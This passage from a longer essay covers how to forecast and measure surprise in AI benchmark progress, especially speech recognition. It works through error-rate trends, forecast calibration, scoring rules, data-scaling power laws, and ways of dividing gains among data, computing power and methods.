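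A forecaster who started from the most recent results would have been much less surprised. IBM reported error rates of 8.0% at Interspeech 2015 and 6.6% at Interspeech 2016, a decline of 17.5% in a year. Continuing that rate of decline for one more month gives 6.5% for October 2016.

| Earlier results extended | Error expected in October 2016 | How the actual 5.8% compares |
|---|---|---|
| Decline from 1995 to 2004 | 3.8% | Nearly four years late |
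| Standstill at 14% | 14% | 7.6 years of 1995–2004 progress ahead |
| IBM's decline from 2015 to 2016 | 6.5% | About seven months ahead |

The last baseline also predicted the following year well. For 2017, it gives error rates of 5.4% on Switchboard and 10.6% on CallHome, and IBM's system got 5.5% and 10.3%. Microsoft's 5.1% on Switchboard that August was somewhat better than the baseline.

Even so, insiders were astonished in 2016. Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, commented on Language Log that he hadn't believed parity was possible that year. But parity depends on the human error rate as well as the machine's, and the human figure had changed. At IBM's recent pace of improvement, Microsoft's September error rate of 6.3% would have fallen to the old human figure of 4% in early 2019. Then Microsoft measured professional transcribers at 5.9%, which put parity within immediate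 reach. Most of the surprise about the milestone came from this new human baseline, and the machine's score accounted for only a few months of it.

The 2015 to 2017 figures all come from the same test calls, but Saon notes on his chart that the 1995 and 2004 points come from other test sets. IBM's 2017 system got 7.7% of the words wrong on the 2004 evaluation calls and 5.5% on the usual Switchboard test, so the 2004 calls were about 1.4 times as hard for it. Dividing both old points by 1.4 lowers the forecast for 2016 from 3.8% to 2.7%. Replacing only the 1995 point, with the 50% that another laboratory reported that year, lowers it from 3.8% to 3.1%. Neither correction is exact, and the first would imply that systems got worse between 2004 and the early 2010s. All of these forecasts are below the 5.8% reached in 2016, so that result was not early by the standard of the 1990s.

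A forecast of 3.8% should also have looked doubtful because even very careful transcribers disagree on more than 4% of the words in such calls. A trend that falls by the same proportion every year must level off before it reaches 3.8%, so a forecaster extending it should write down where she thinks the error rate will stop falling.

A trend line also gives only a single expected score, with no probabilities, so it doesn't show whether a result seven months ahead of the line is common or rare.

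### Place in the forecast distribution

A forecast distribution gives the probability needed to measure surprise. If F(x) is the chance a forecaster gave to a score of x or lower, a result of x lies at percentile 100 × F(x) of her forecast. A result at the 97th percentile means that she gave only a 3% chance to anything higher. To count surprises in both directions, she can double the smaller tail probability, which here gives a 6% chance of a result at least that extreme in either direction if her forecast was right.

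The most useful test of this kind for perception is the Hypermind contest, which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, opened in August 2021. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June from 2022 to 2025. One was the Something-Something v2 videos. Another used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and scored the share of pictures a system still classifies correctly after an attacker alters them to fool it. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, which people hardly notice. The other two were MATH and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams.

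| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Forecast for June 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 83% | 77.5% |
| Altered CIFAR-10 pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | 81% | 73.7% |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 32% | 87.9% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 68% | 90.0% |

The 2024 results come from the essay *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s*, which compares the 2021 forecasts with public leaderboard scores. The contest's rules barred systems trained on the test questions, so a judge applying them might have accepted a lower MATH score. That would hardly matter, because Steinhardt accepted a score of 69.6% for June 2023 in his follow-up post *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, already more than double the forecast for 2024.

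In 2022 both vision results were inside the 90% intervals, though somewhat towards the edges of the forecast distributions. The video result was above the median and the result on altered pictures was below it. Both text results were outside the 90% intervals. The MATH score was close to the 52% that forecasters had expected for June 2025, so it came almost three years early. Its developers published it on the day the question closed, and the same forecast would have looked far better if they had published a day later.

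By 2024 forecasters had gone from slightly underestimating progress on video to clearly overestimating it. Their forecast missed by 5.5 percentage points on the videos and 7.3 on the altered pictures, but the video miss was larger when measured in years of progress. The error on the videos fell only from 24.7% to 22.5% in two years. At the same proportional rate, it would take another six years to reach the forecast 17%. The error on the altered pictures fell from 33.4% to 26.3%, a rate that would reach the forecast 19% in under three years. These estimates are rough because each trend rests on only two data points. Still, the contest's participants seem to have misjudged video more badly than robustness to attack.

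Evidence about June 2025 is thinner. On MATH, the crowd's median forecast was 52%, with most of its probability between about 40% and 60%, and systems have since scored 97.3% on a subset of 500 problems. On video, *Exploring Multi-Order Self-Similarity for Motion Understanding* (2026) compares systems that score between 65.9% and 74.3%, all below the 2024 best, but it covers only selected kinds of system, so it does not establish the record. For the altered pictures, *Auto-ART* (2026) calls a system with 70.69% the state of the art, although the leaderboard it took its models from had reached 73.71% two years earlier. A forecaster who used that paper to resolve her question would record a miss three points larger than the true one.

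Steinhardt had expected slower progress on MATH than the contest's forecasters did. In July 2022, after the first results, he published his own forecast distributions for June 2023. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result, 86.4%, at his 66th. If his distributions were right, results at least that far from the median would occur 82% of the time for MATH and 68% of the time for MMLU, so neither is surprising. The Hypermind crowd also made new forecasts that summer. Its MATH forecast was consistent with the result, but the MMLU result again fell far outside its distribution.

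### Too narrow, or centred in the wrong place

A result far in the tail of a forecaster's distribution can mean that she was overconfident and made the distribution too narrow, or that she put its centre in the wrong place. In the first case she should make her next distribution wider and keep her view of the pace of progress, and in the second she should change that view.

According to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, the contest's forecasters thought a score above 20% on MATH in 2022 was extremely unlikely. Suppose that meant a 5% chance, and that their forecast was a bell curve centered on 12.7%. Its standard deviation would then be about 4.4 points, and the actual score of 50.3% would be 8.5 standard deviations above the median. For 50.3% to fall at the 95th percentile, the standard deviation would have to be 23 points, about five times as large, and the curve would then put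 29% of its probability on scores below zero.

A lopsided forecast with a long upper tail might have given the MATH result a reasonable probability, but a wider bell curve could not have. One reader of Steinhardt's results argued in hindsight that even a score of 80% should have been given more than a 5% chance, because researchers had tried so few systems on MATH by 2021. MMLU is less clear-cut, because the result was only about ten points above the median, and the software's limit on the width of forecasts may account for much of the miss.

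With a series of forecasts, the direction of the misses helps to tell the two faults apart. A forecaster can divide each miss by the standard deviation she had stated:

z = (result − median) / standard deviation

If her forecasts are good, the z values average about 0 and mostly lie between −2 and 2. Values such as 2.5, −2.4, 2.1 and −2.6 mean that her centres were about right but her distributions were too narrow. If the values are more like 2.5, 2.4, 2.1 and 2.6, she expected too little progress. Widening her distributions would then make the z values smaller, but her forecasts would still be centred too low.

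A forecaster should measure surprise separately for each field. When the four contest benchmarks in 2024 are pooled, two results missed the median forecast by a wide margin above and two below, which looks like overconfidence around a correct median. Split by field, both vision forecasts were too high and both text forecasts were far too low. The video forecasts were too low in 2022 and too high in 2024, which suggests a third fault, a forecast path that started too low and rose too steeply.

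Respondents could add 80% intervals to their forecasts for 2025, so Epoch AI's review can be used to check whether those intervals were too narrow or too wide. Across the five capability benchmarks, 557 of the 684 valid intervals (81%) contained the result.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
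| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer desktop) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

The 81% looks like almost perfect calibration, but every respondent to a question faced the same outcome, so the 684 intervals amount to only five tests. The 86% for OSWorld probably refers to an earlier verdict of 66.3%, which the reviewers later raised to 72.6%. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores do not measure quite the same thing.

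The Cybench median was 20 points too low, but the organisers had told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, when OpenAI's o1 model had already scored 45% in a US government test. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that the organisers had not known of that test. Respondents who extrapolated from 35% therefore started from a baseline that was ten points too low.

The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% was almost exactly right, but only because it combined two groups whose medians were wrong in opposite directions. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the test, where the previous record was 2%. Respondents who answered before the announcement had a median about 30 points below the eventual result, and those who answered afterwards had one about 10 points above it. Measuring surprise by the combined median alone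 would miss both errors.

### Scoring yes-or-no forecasts

Milestones need a different measure, since the outcome is only that the event happened by the date or did not. For N forecasts with probabilities pᵢ and outcomes oᵢ (1 or 0), the formula for the Brier score is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Forecasters like this rule because it rewards them for stating what they believe. Suppose a milestone has a 15% chance of arriving by a certain date. Forecasting 15% gives an expected penalty of 0.15 × 0.85² + 0.85 × 0.15², or about 0.13. Forecasting 0% raises it to 0.15, and forecasting 50% raises it to 0.25. No other forecast has a lower expected penalty than 15%. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and Hypermind also used one to pay its contestants.

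For example, the gamma curve fitted to the median answers in the 2016 survey gives machines about a 15% chance of being able to transcribe accented speech in noise within 5.5 years. If they had reached this milestone by then, as Levermore (2023) judged in his review of the survey, the penalty is (0.15 − 1)², or about 0.72. If they had not, it is 0.02. If Levermore had counted the full 6.5 years between the survey and his review, the curve would have given a 22% chance and a penalty of 0.60.

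A penalty of 0.72 is severe, but it doesn't show that the forecast was bad, because events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven, and even a perfect forecaster would receive the same penalty each time. Distinguishing bad luck from bad judgment requires a collection of forecasts.

The Brier score also distinguishes poorly between extreme surprises, because its penalty cannot exceed 1. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% receives a penalty of 0.98 and a forecast of 0.01% receives 1.00, although the second forecaster considered the event a hundred times less likely. The logarithmic score, −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what happened, separates them, at 4.6 and 9.2. The transcription forecast scores 1.9. The logarithmic score is better for measuring how surprising a single event was, while the Brier score suits a long record in which one extremely overconfident forecast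 should not dominate the result.

### The 2016 milestones together

Levermore scored the median forecasts for all 32 narrow tasks in the 2016 survey and got a Brier score of 0.21. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and random numbers between 0% and 100% about 0.33. He estimated that the experts expected about nine milestones to have arrived, and he counted ten.

He also checked how the experts would have scored had they been more or less optimistic. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Multiplying and dividing by 1.2 gave 0.25 and 0.24. The pace of progress the experts predicted was therefore about right, at least for these tasks over this period.

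A stricter baseline is a forecaster who knows nothing about the individual tasks and gives every milestone the same 28% chance (nine out of 32). This forecaster would have scored 0.22, so by that standard the experts gained almost nothing from their detailed knowledge of which tasks were easy.

Levermore's rounding probably hides some of the forecasters' skill, however, because it turned every forecast into 10% (24 milestones), 50% (seven) or 90% (one). The original forecasts for those 24 milestones ranged from nearly zero to almost 50%. Six of the 24 arrived, including transcription, and their penalties of 0.81 each make up about 70% of the total. Treating all 24 as 20% forecasts would lower the overall score to 0.20.

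To test whether the experts knew which tasks would be achieved sooner, Levermore shuffled their forecasts at random among the milestones. The shuffled set scored 0.31, much worse than the 0.21 for their actual forecasts. But he shuffled only once, and the average over all possible shuffles, which can be calculated from his table, is about 0.27. The experts had some idea of the order in which the milestones would arrive, but less than the single shuffle suggests.

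The score also depends on his verdicts, several of which his readers disputed. If he had judged transcription unmet, the score would have improved from 0.21 to 0.19. He acknowledges that laboratories may have reached milestones without telling anyone, and that accuracy over five years may be a poor guide to accuracy over thirty.

Asterisk is more enthusiastic, calling the experts' accuracy "mind-boggling" because only one outcome, for Angry Birds, fell outside their confidence intervals. But few of those intervals could yet have proved too early, because a task that has not been achieved counts as a miss only after its 90% date. By February 2023 that date had passed for three tasks: Angry Birds, poker and grouping images of unseen objects. With so few tasks, one late miss in three is about what one would expect from intervals that leave a 10% chance of a later date, so it is not evidence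 of extraordinary foresight.

The experts also made opposite errors in different fields, which the good overall count does not show. Levermore found that AI progress in writing and coding was faster than the experts expected, while progress in games and robotics was slower. Perception showed no clear pattern. Of the vision and speech tasks, he counted transcription and image grouping as achieved, but not recognising an object from one example, translating speech in a new language or reading text aloud.

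### Later reviews of forecasting accuracy

The 2016 survey's respondents may have had an easier period to forecast. AI Impacts repeated the survey in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Planned Obsolescence judged the 2022 forecasts less accurate than the 2016 ones because, within months, AI systems could write a high-school history essay and answer factual questions, which respondents had expected to take years.

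A good record on one kind of question does not carry over to another. In Epoch AI's review, forecasters did well on the capability benchmarks, but their median forecast of AI companies' revenue was only about half the true figure. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark forecasts for the next twelve months than those who expected them later, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

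The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a longer period. From June to October 2022, the institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast and debate risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers, and the two groups were equally accurate overall. This result combines all four subjects, so the groups may still have differed on AI benchmarks. It also doesn't show how accurate either group was.

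A forecaster can be surprised by something that has already happened, as the tournament's MATH question shows. In the first round, the superforecasters put only a 5% chance on a score above 55% in 2024, apparently because many had not taken account of the 50.3% result, which came out close to the first-round deadline. The AI experts' final median was 80%, and the score reported in June 2024 was 87.9%. A forecaster who learns of an outcome late should measure her surprise against what was public when she made the forecast. Otherwise she will attribute the error to her view of progress when she had simply missed a published result.

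Reviews of forecasts on the platform Metaculus are also mixed. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published an analysis of 111 Metaculus questions about AI, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. It summarises two earlier studies. One, from July 2021, found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The other, from March 2023, found that the platform's Brier score on some AI questions was worse than its average over all subjects. Correcting for the apparent bias in the summer of 2021 would have made a forecaster's next predictions worse, because the contest's forecasters were about to underestimate progress on MATH.

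Reviewing forecasts early can bias the results toward finding them too slow, because a milestone reached ahead of its date proves a forecast too slow at once, while a forecast that was too fast cannot fail until its deadline has passed. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored ten of its forecaster's own predictions for the year five months early. A forecast of how long a software task AI could complete had already proved too conservative by March. Another prediction, that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, also seemed to have failed, but a closer look made the case more ambiguous.

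## Explaining a surprise: data, computing power, methods and effort

A forecaster can't tell from how surprising a result was whether to expect another like it. Suppose two laboratories each halve their error rate on a speech test in a year. One collected ten times as many recordings, and the other found a better way to train on the recordings it already had. The first laboratory would need a hundred times its original collection to halve its error rate again the same way, and that many recordings may not exist. The second may not find another such improvement, but competitors can copy its method within months and combine it with their own data.

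Extending a trend without asking what drives it can give absurd dates. In *Research Challenges in the Automation of Spoken Language Interaction* (2005), Moore used the popular observation that word error rates fall by about 10% a year to estimate when each kind of speech recognition would be accurate enough to compete with other ways of entering data. The dates were 1995 for letters of the alphabet, 2012 for conversation and 2030 for strings of digits. But in 2005 recognisers still could not take down spelled words reliably, and digits are much easier to recognise than conversation. Moore concluded that the impression of steady progress was misleading.

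### How error falls as training data grows

The cause that researchers have measured most carefully is the amount of training data. In most experiments the learning curve has the form

error = a × n^(−b)

where n is the amount of data, a depends on the task and the method, and b sets how steeply the error falls. Multiplying the data by k multiplies the error by k^(−b). With b = 0.2, ten times the data leaves 10^(−0.2), or 63%, of the errors, a cut of 37%. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.2) = 2⁵ = 32 times the data. A recogniser with a 10% error rate after 1,000 hours of speech would get 5% after 32,000 hours and 2.5% after about a million.

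Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on subsets of a large collection to find b, with each subset about twice the size of the one before. For each subset they searched for the network size that worked best. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time, spread over many machines. For speech they trained two recognisers with quite different designs on up to 11,940 hours of recordings.

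| Task and measure | b | Cut in error from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, wrong characters | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| ImageNet, first choice wrong (top-1 error) | 0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
| ImageNet, top-5 error | 0.488 | 67% | 4 times |
| German to English translation, wrong word pieces | 0.128 | 26% | 225 times |

The two ImageNet rows are for the same networks and photographs but different measures, so a forecaster has to use the exponent for the measure she is forecasting.

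Both speech recognisers had the same exponent, and so did different designs in the other fields. Better designs lowered a but did not change b. If that holds generally, a new method cuts the error by a fixed percentage once, while tenfold increases in data cut it by the same percentage each time. But Hestness and colleagues compared only neural networks of the mid-2010s, and they encouraged others to look for ways of changing b.

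The formula fails when there is too little data or when the network is too small to benefit from more. With fewer than about 25 photographs per class, the ImageNet networks did no better than guessing. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters (adjustable numbers) stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours.

Even a large enough network eventually meets a floor, because some speech is unintelligible and some reference transcripts are wrong. The more general form of the curve, which *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR* (2025) gives for data, network size and computing power alike, adds a constant for errors that no amount of scaling removes:

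error = c + a × n^(−b)

Suppose the error rate is 5%, the floor c is 3% and b is 0.2. Ten times the data removes 37% of the two percentage points above the floor, so the error falls to about 4.3%. A forecaster who ignored the floor would have expected 3.2%. She can estimate c by fitting it along with a and b. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, fitted all three for networks trained to predict upcoming sound, and their formula matched the results over a hundredfold range of both data and network size.

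The formula also assumes that the new data resemble the old. *Decoding the decoder* (2026), a study of speech recognition from brain implants, fitted a power law to up to 8,800 training examples and extended it to 100,000. It warns that the extrapolation is valid only if the signal stays stable, but electrodes drift over months.

Speech recordings have the opposite problem, since more of the same may add little. In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained six speech recognisers of the same size on between 11,250 and 360,000 hours of speech in up to 150 languages. Up to 180,000 hours, the recordings came from the same mixture of sources, and by that point results had worsened for some languages and stopped improving for Korean, Polish and Dutch. Adding another 180,000 hours from a different collection greatly improved results for those three. Across languages, the number of training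 hours explained only about half the variation in error rates.

### Roger Moore's estimate

In *There's No Data Like More Data* (2001), Moore asked how many hours of speech a recogniser would need to match a human listener. He found a rare published table of error rates for different amounts of training data, for a system that transcribed broadcast news. Its word error rate was 26.4% with 8 hours and 21.0% with 140 hours. The error rate fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the hours, by about 4.3 percentage points for every tenfold increase. Extending the line to zero error gave about 10 million hours.

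He compared this with how much speech people hear. From studies of families and rough guesses about adult life, he estimated that a two-year-old has heard about 1,000 hours, a ten-year-old about 10,000 and an 80-year-old about 150,000. A recogniser trained on 10,000 hours would still have an error rate of about 12%. Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and Human Listeners*, added newer results from the same laboratory. The older results now gave a requirement of 3 to 10 million hours, and the newer ones 600,000 to 800,000. Two years later he estimated that cutting the error rate to a fifth would require 100,000 to 1,000,000 hours.

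The range is wide because Moore extended lines covering less than 150 hours to thousands of times that length. The choice of curve matters just as much. A power law through the first and last points of the 2001 table passes within half a point of the other three, so there is little reason in the data to prefer the straight line. But the power law's b is only 0.08, and at 10 million hours it predicts an error rate of 8.6%, not zero.

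An error rate of zero was also a stricter target than human listeners meet. On the 2001 line, reaching an error rate of 5%, similar to that of professionals transcribing telephone calls, would require roughly 700,000 hours. This figure is crude because broadcast news and telephone calls are not equally hard for people or machines.

Moore concluded that the field needed to make the line steeper by changing its approach to extract more from each hour of recording, rather than by collecting so much speech.

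### What changed in speech recognition

That change of approach came around 2012. Until then, most speech recognisers used hidden Markov models, and used mixtures of bell curves to estimate how well each hundredth of a second of sound matched each state of the model. Engineers then replaced the mixtures with deep neural networks and kept most of the rest of the system. The networks could take in a longer stretch of sound at once and learn which of its features mattered.

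The later progress on Switchboard came from better networks and the computing power needed to train them, not from more recordings. IBM trained both its 2004 system and its record-breaking systems of 2015 to 2017 on about 2,000 hours of telephone speech. If the error rate is inversely proportional to training hours raised to the power b, with b at 0.3, cutting it from 14% to Microsoft's 5.8% through data alone would have taken nearly 19 times as many hours.

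The next advance came from recurrent networks, which process sound in order and keep a memory of what came before. According to the timeline in Moore's *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, Google announced in July 2015 that a recurrent network called long short-term memory (LSTM) had helped it cut transcription errors by 49% in its voicemail and telephone services. In the same month Li Deng of Microsoft, a leading speech researcher, said that deep learning's "low-hanging fruit" had all been taken. Over the next two years the best error rate on Switchboard fell by another 36%, from 8.0% to 5.1%.

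Microsoft's 2016 system used both recurrent networks and convolutional ones, which slide small pattern detectors across a chart of the sound's frequencies, much as an image classifier does across a photograph. Recurrent networks also predicted likely next words. The researchers trained the sound-processing networks on whole utterances, making the correct transcript more probable relative to all its competitors, whereas older training had judged each slice of sound separately. Combining several recognisers gave about 9% fewer errors than the best single one.

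Other laboratories went further and replaced the whole chain of components with one network that turns sound directly into letters. Baidu announced such a system, Deep Speech, in December 2014. Its successor was one of the two recognisers in the learning-curve experiments of Hestness and colleagues. Their b of 0.3 is far above the 0.08 in Moore's first table, and above the roughly 0.13 that his later table gives for carefully transcribed recordings. The comparison is rough, because they counted wrong characters rather than wrong words, as Moore's tables do, and enlarged the network along with the data. Still, their result fits the steeper line Moore had asked for.

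Single networks of this kind need no expert-made pronunciation dictionary or precise alignment of sounds, so developers could train them on huge, loosely labelled collections. OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, paired with transcripts already posted there. That is close to the "few hundred thousand hours" that Brundage had guessed in his review of his 2017 forecasts. The benefit showed mostly on varied, everyday recordings. On LibriSpeech's clean test, Chen and colleagues list a word error rate of 2.0% for a later version of Whisper, compared with 1.5% for Canary, an Nvidia model that covers only four languages.

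| Listener or recogniser | Hours of speech |
|---|---|
| A two-year-old (Moore's estimate) | 1,000 |
| IBM's Switchboard systems, 2015–2017 | about 2,000 |
| A ten-year-old (Moore's estimate) | 10,000 |
| Baidu's experiments, 2017 | 11,940 |
| An 80-year-old (Moore's estimate) | 150,000 |
| OWLS, 2025 | 360,000 |
| Whisper, 2022 | 680,000 |
| Near-zero error (Moore's 2003 estimates) | 600,000 to 10 million |
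| Qwen3, 2026 | 40 million |

Moore was right that telephone speech did not need millions of hours, since better methods matched bulk transcribers using about twice as much speech as a two-year-old has heard. But he underestimated how much speech companies would be able and willing to collect. Qwen3's 40 million hours are four times his highest figure and equal about 270 human lifetimes of listening. Even the best recognisers still make errors, so the straight-line extrapolation to zero errors was wrong, though the largest collections spread their hours across many languages.

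Developers have also enlarged the networks. By 2022 researchers had trained recognisers with 10 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues later trained a series with 0.25 to 18 billion. The average error rate on six English benchmarks fell from 12.1% for the smallest recogniser in the series to 6.3% for the one with 9 billion parameters. The eightfold increase from 0.25 to 2 billion parameters cut the error by about 41%, and the further increase to 9 billion cut the remaining error by 11%. In the power law, b for network size fell from about 0.26 to 0.08, as one would expect as the error rate nears a floor. On the 50 languages with the least training data, going from 1 to 9 billion parameters still lowered the average error rate from 59% to 45%.

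Many recent speech recognisers attach a sound-processing component to a large language model. The language model has already learned from text which words tend to follow which, so hours of audio are no longer a full measure of the data used to train the system.

### Dividing a gain among its causes

If the power law holds for several inputs at once, a forecaster can calculate what each contributed. *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription* (2025) does this for versions of Whisper adapted to song lyrics. It uses the formula

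WER = A × M^(−α) × D^(−β)

where M is the number of parameters and D the hours of training data. The predictions came close to the measured error rates, but these were the same measurements that had produced the formula, so this was not a test on new systems.

Suppose a recogniser's WER falls from 10% to 5% after its developers use eight times as much data and a new network design, and b for data was 0.2 in earlier experiments. The extra data alone would have lowered the error to 6.6%, so the new design accounts for the fall from 6.6% to 5%. Counted this way, 3.4 points of the improvement come from the data and 1.6 from the design. But the forecaster could equally well count the design first. It removes 24% of the errors, which lowers the rate from 10% to 7.6%, and the data then account for the remaining 2.6 points. The share of the improvement credited to data is therefore 68% if the data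 are counted first and 52% if the design is.

Averaging over all possible orders gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, and here the data's share is 60%. Taking logarithms turns percentage cuts that multiply into amounts that add, so the order no longer matters. The data's share is then almost the same, 0.2 × ln 8 / ln 2 = 60%.

How much of the improvement a forecaster attributes to data and how much to design changes the forecast for next year. If the developers can only double their data and have no new design, the curve predicts an error of 4.4%. A forecaster who expected the error to halve again would predict 2.5%.

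### Methods and computing power on ImageNet

ImageNet suits this kind of study because its main training set stayed the same for years. The competition's winning error rate fell by more than three quarters from 2012 to 2015 without any additional training photographs, so better networks and more computing power must have produced the gain. Later record-setting systems also trained on far more pictures.

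Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, set out to separate these causes. They collected the publication year, training data, estimated computing power and top-1 accuracy of 124 image classifiers, and fitted

accuracy = s(C) × s(D)

C = α₁ + α₂ × (year − 2012) + α₃ × log(computing power)

D = β₁ + β₂ × (year − 2012) + β₃ × log(number of pictures)

The function s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, abundant computing power cannot make up for a severe shortage of pictures, or the other way round. The terms containing the year measure methods, meaning how much more the same computing power or the same pictures achieved each year. The researchers then averaged over the orders, as above.

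| From | To | Gain in accuracy | Methods | Computing power | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | ResNet-50 (2015) | 23.7 points | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 24.8 points | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 6.6 points | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Across all the comparisons, methods accounted for between 25% and 71% of the gain. Methods mattered more in the early years and computing power more in the later ones, so a forecaster who assumed that the mixture of 2012 to 2015 would continue would have expected too much from new methods. Better methods mostly reduced the computing power needed, and did little to reduce the data needed. By the central estimate, the computing power needed for a given result halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

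The study's measure of "methods" includes everything other than computing power and data that improved with time, such as faster software libraries. The formula also assumes that methods improved at a constant rate, because 124 systems, most of them recent, were too few to show whether the pace had changed.

An earlier analysis, which Erdil and Besiroglu discuss, did not use such formulas. It re-ran 15 well-known networks and found that the computing needed to match AlexNet's accuracy had halved every 16 months. The halving time depends on the accuracy chosen, however. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60% and less than one month for 88%, because old designs could hardly reach 88% with any amount of computing.

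Experiments can separate the causes more directly. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a digit recogniser from 1989 and added modern techniques, without extra data or computing power, and the error rate fell by more than half. Other researchers have run new programs for large planning problems on old computers, and old programs on new ones. Computers had become about 20 times faster, and the programs had improved by a factor of 9 for one class of problem and about 50 for another. Interpreting such a swap requires no statistical formula, and speech laboratories could run one by training an old design on a new dataset.

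### Halving each input

In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers to estimate how much AI progress would have been lost over the past decade if only half as much of one input had been available. The five inputs were researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on larger and more available datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have mattered most, and halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms least. But they rated all five as substantial, and Grace and colleagues thought the answers were too similar to support the common view that cheaper computing is the dominant cause.

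This ranking seems to conflict with the ImageNet study, where methods contributed about as much to progress as computing power. The two results can be at least partly reconciled, because cheap computing helps researchers find better methods by letting them try more ideas. A survey respondent can credit that benefit to computing, but Erdil and Besiroglu's formula counts it under methods. The survey also covered all of AI, while the study covered only one benchmark.

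The wording may also have confused people. Far more respondents than expected answered 0% or 100%, which made the researchers suspect misunderstandings. For someone who thinks computing power doubled ten times in the decade, "half as much" could mean nine doublings, which gives half the final amount, or five, which is half the growth. With an exponent of 0.2, nine doublings would leave the error rate only 15% higher than its actual level, while five would leave it twice as high. The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers consider several inputs important, but weak evidence about the size of each one's effect.

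### An itemised forecast

Forecasters can use the same list of causes to explain a past gain and to predict a future one. Steinhardt's forecast for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, is a good template, although it concerns text. In July 2022, when Google's Minerva model held the record at 50.3%, he and his research group spent an hour listing possible sources of improvement, and he published the reasoning in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. A year later, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 held the record at 69.6%, and he estimated where the gain had come from.

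| Source of gain | Expected in 2022 (percentage points) | His estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of many answers by something better than majority vote | 8, at most 25 | 0 |
| Training on more mathematical text | about 5 | −1 |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 4, if anyone paid for it | 4 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, at most 10 | 8 |
| A larger model | about 2, if anyone built one | 5 |
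| More general training data | not listed | 2 |

Steinhardt forgot that larger models usually train on more data too, and that a new system can be worse in some respects than the old one. GPT-4, for example, had trained on far less specialised mathematical text than Minerva had. He had also been too cautious about how many of the improvements would happen. A better method of picking answers added about 10 points, but it didn't count because it was trained on data that the rules barred.

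The total was nevertheless close. He had expected a gain of 21 points if a large laboratory tried, with a one-in-four chance of less than 14, and the record rose by 19.3. The estimates in the table add up to 18 points. His figures for the separate causes are guesses, since OpenAI published few details about GPT-4. Errors on individual items can partly cancel, as they did here, so an accurate total is weak evidence that each explanation was right.

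He treated effort as a separate uncertainty. He counted six leading language-model papers since the start of 2019, about 1.7 a year, and calculated an 18% chance that none would appear in the next twelve months (e^(−1.7) ≈ 0.18). After allowing for work aimed specifically at mathematics, he put the chance of no significant progress at 12%. He also checked the list against other evidence. The record had risen by 2.9 points a month since early 2021, and at 60% of that pace it would have reached 71%. Calculation mistakes accounted for about 15 points of Minerva's errors and looked easy to fix. Forecasters on Metaculus expected slightly more than he did, so he raised his median from 71% to 73%.

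A speech forecaster can use the same layout, except that she multiplies the fractions of errors left after each improvement. If she expects one improvement to remove 20% of the errors and another to remove 30% of the rest, together they leave 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, a total cut of 44%.

### Causes that cannot be separated

Some causes work only in combination, and no rule for dividing the credit between them is satisfactory. Chen and colleagues also tested speech translation, using a score in which higher is better. Enlarging the network from 1 to 9 billion parameters raised the English to German score from 16.6 to 28.9. Larger networks hardly helped with Japanese to English, because the training collection contained only one hour of such examples. The benefit of a larger network therefore depends on the amount of data. The benefit of more data may also depend on network size. At a fixed 1 billion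 parameters, extra data made English to German translation worse, and the researchers suspect that the network was too small to make use of it.

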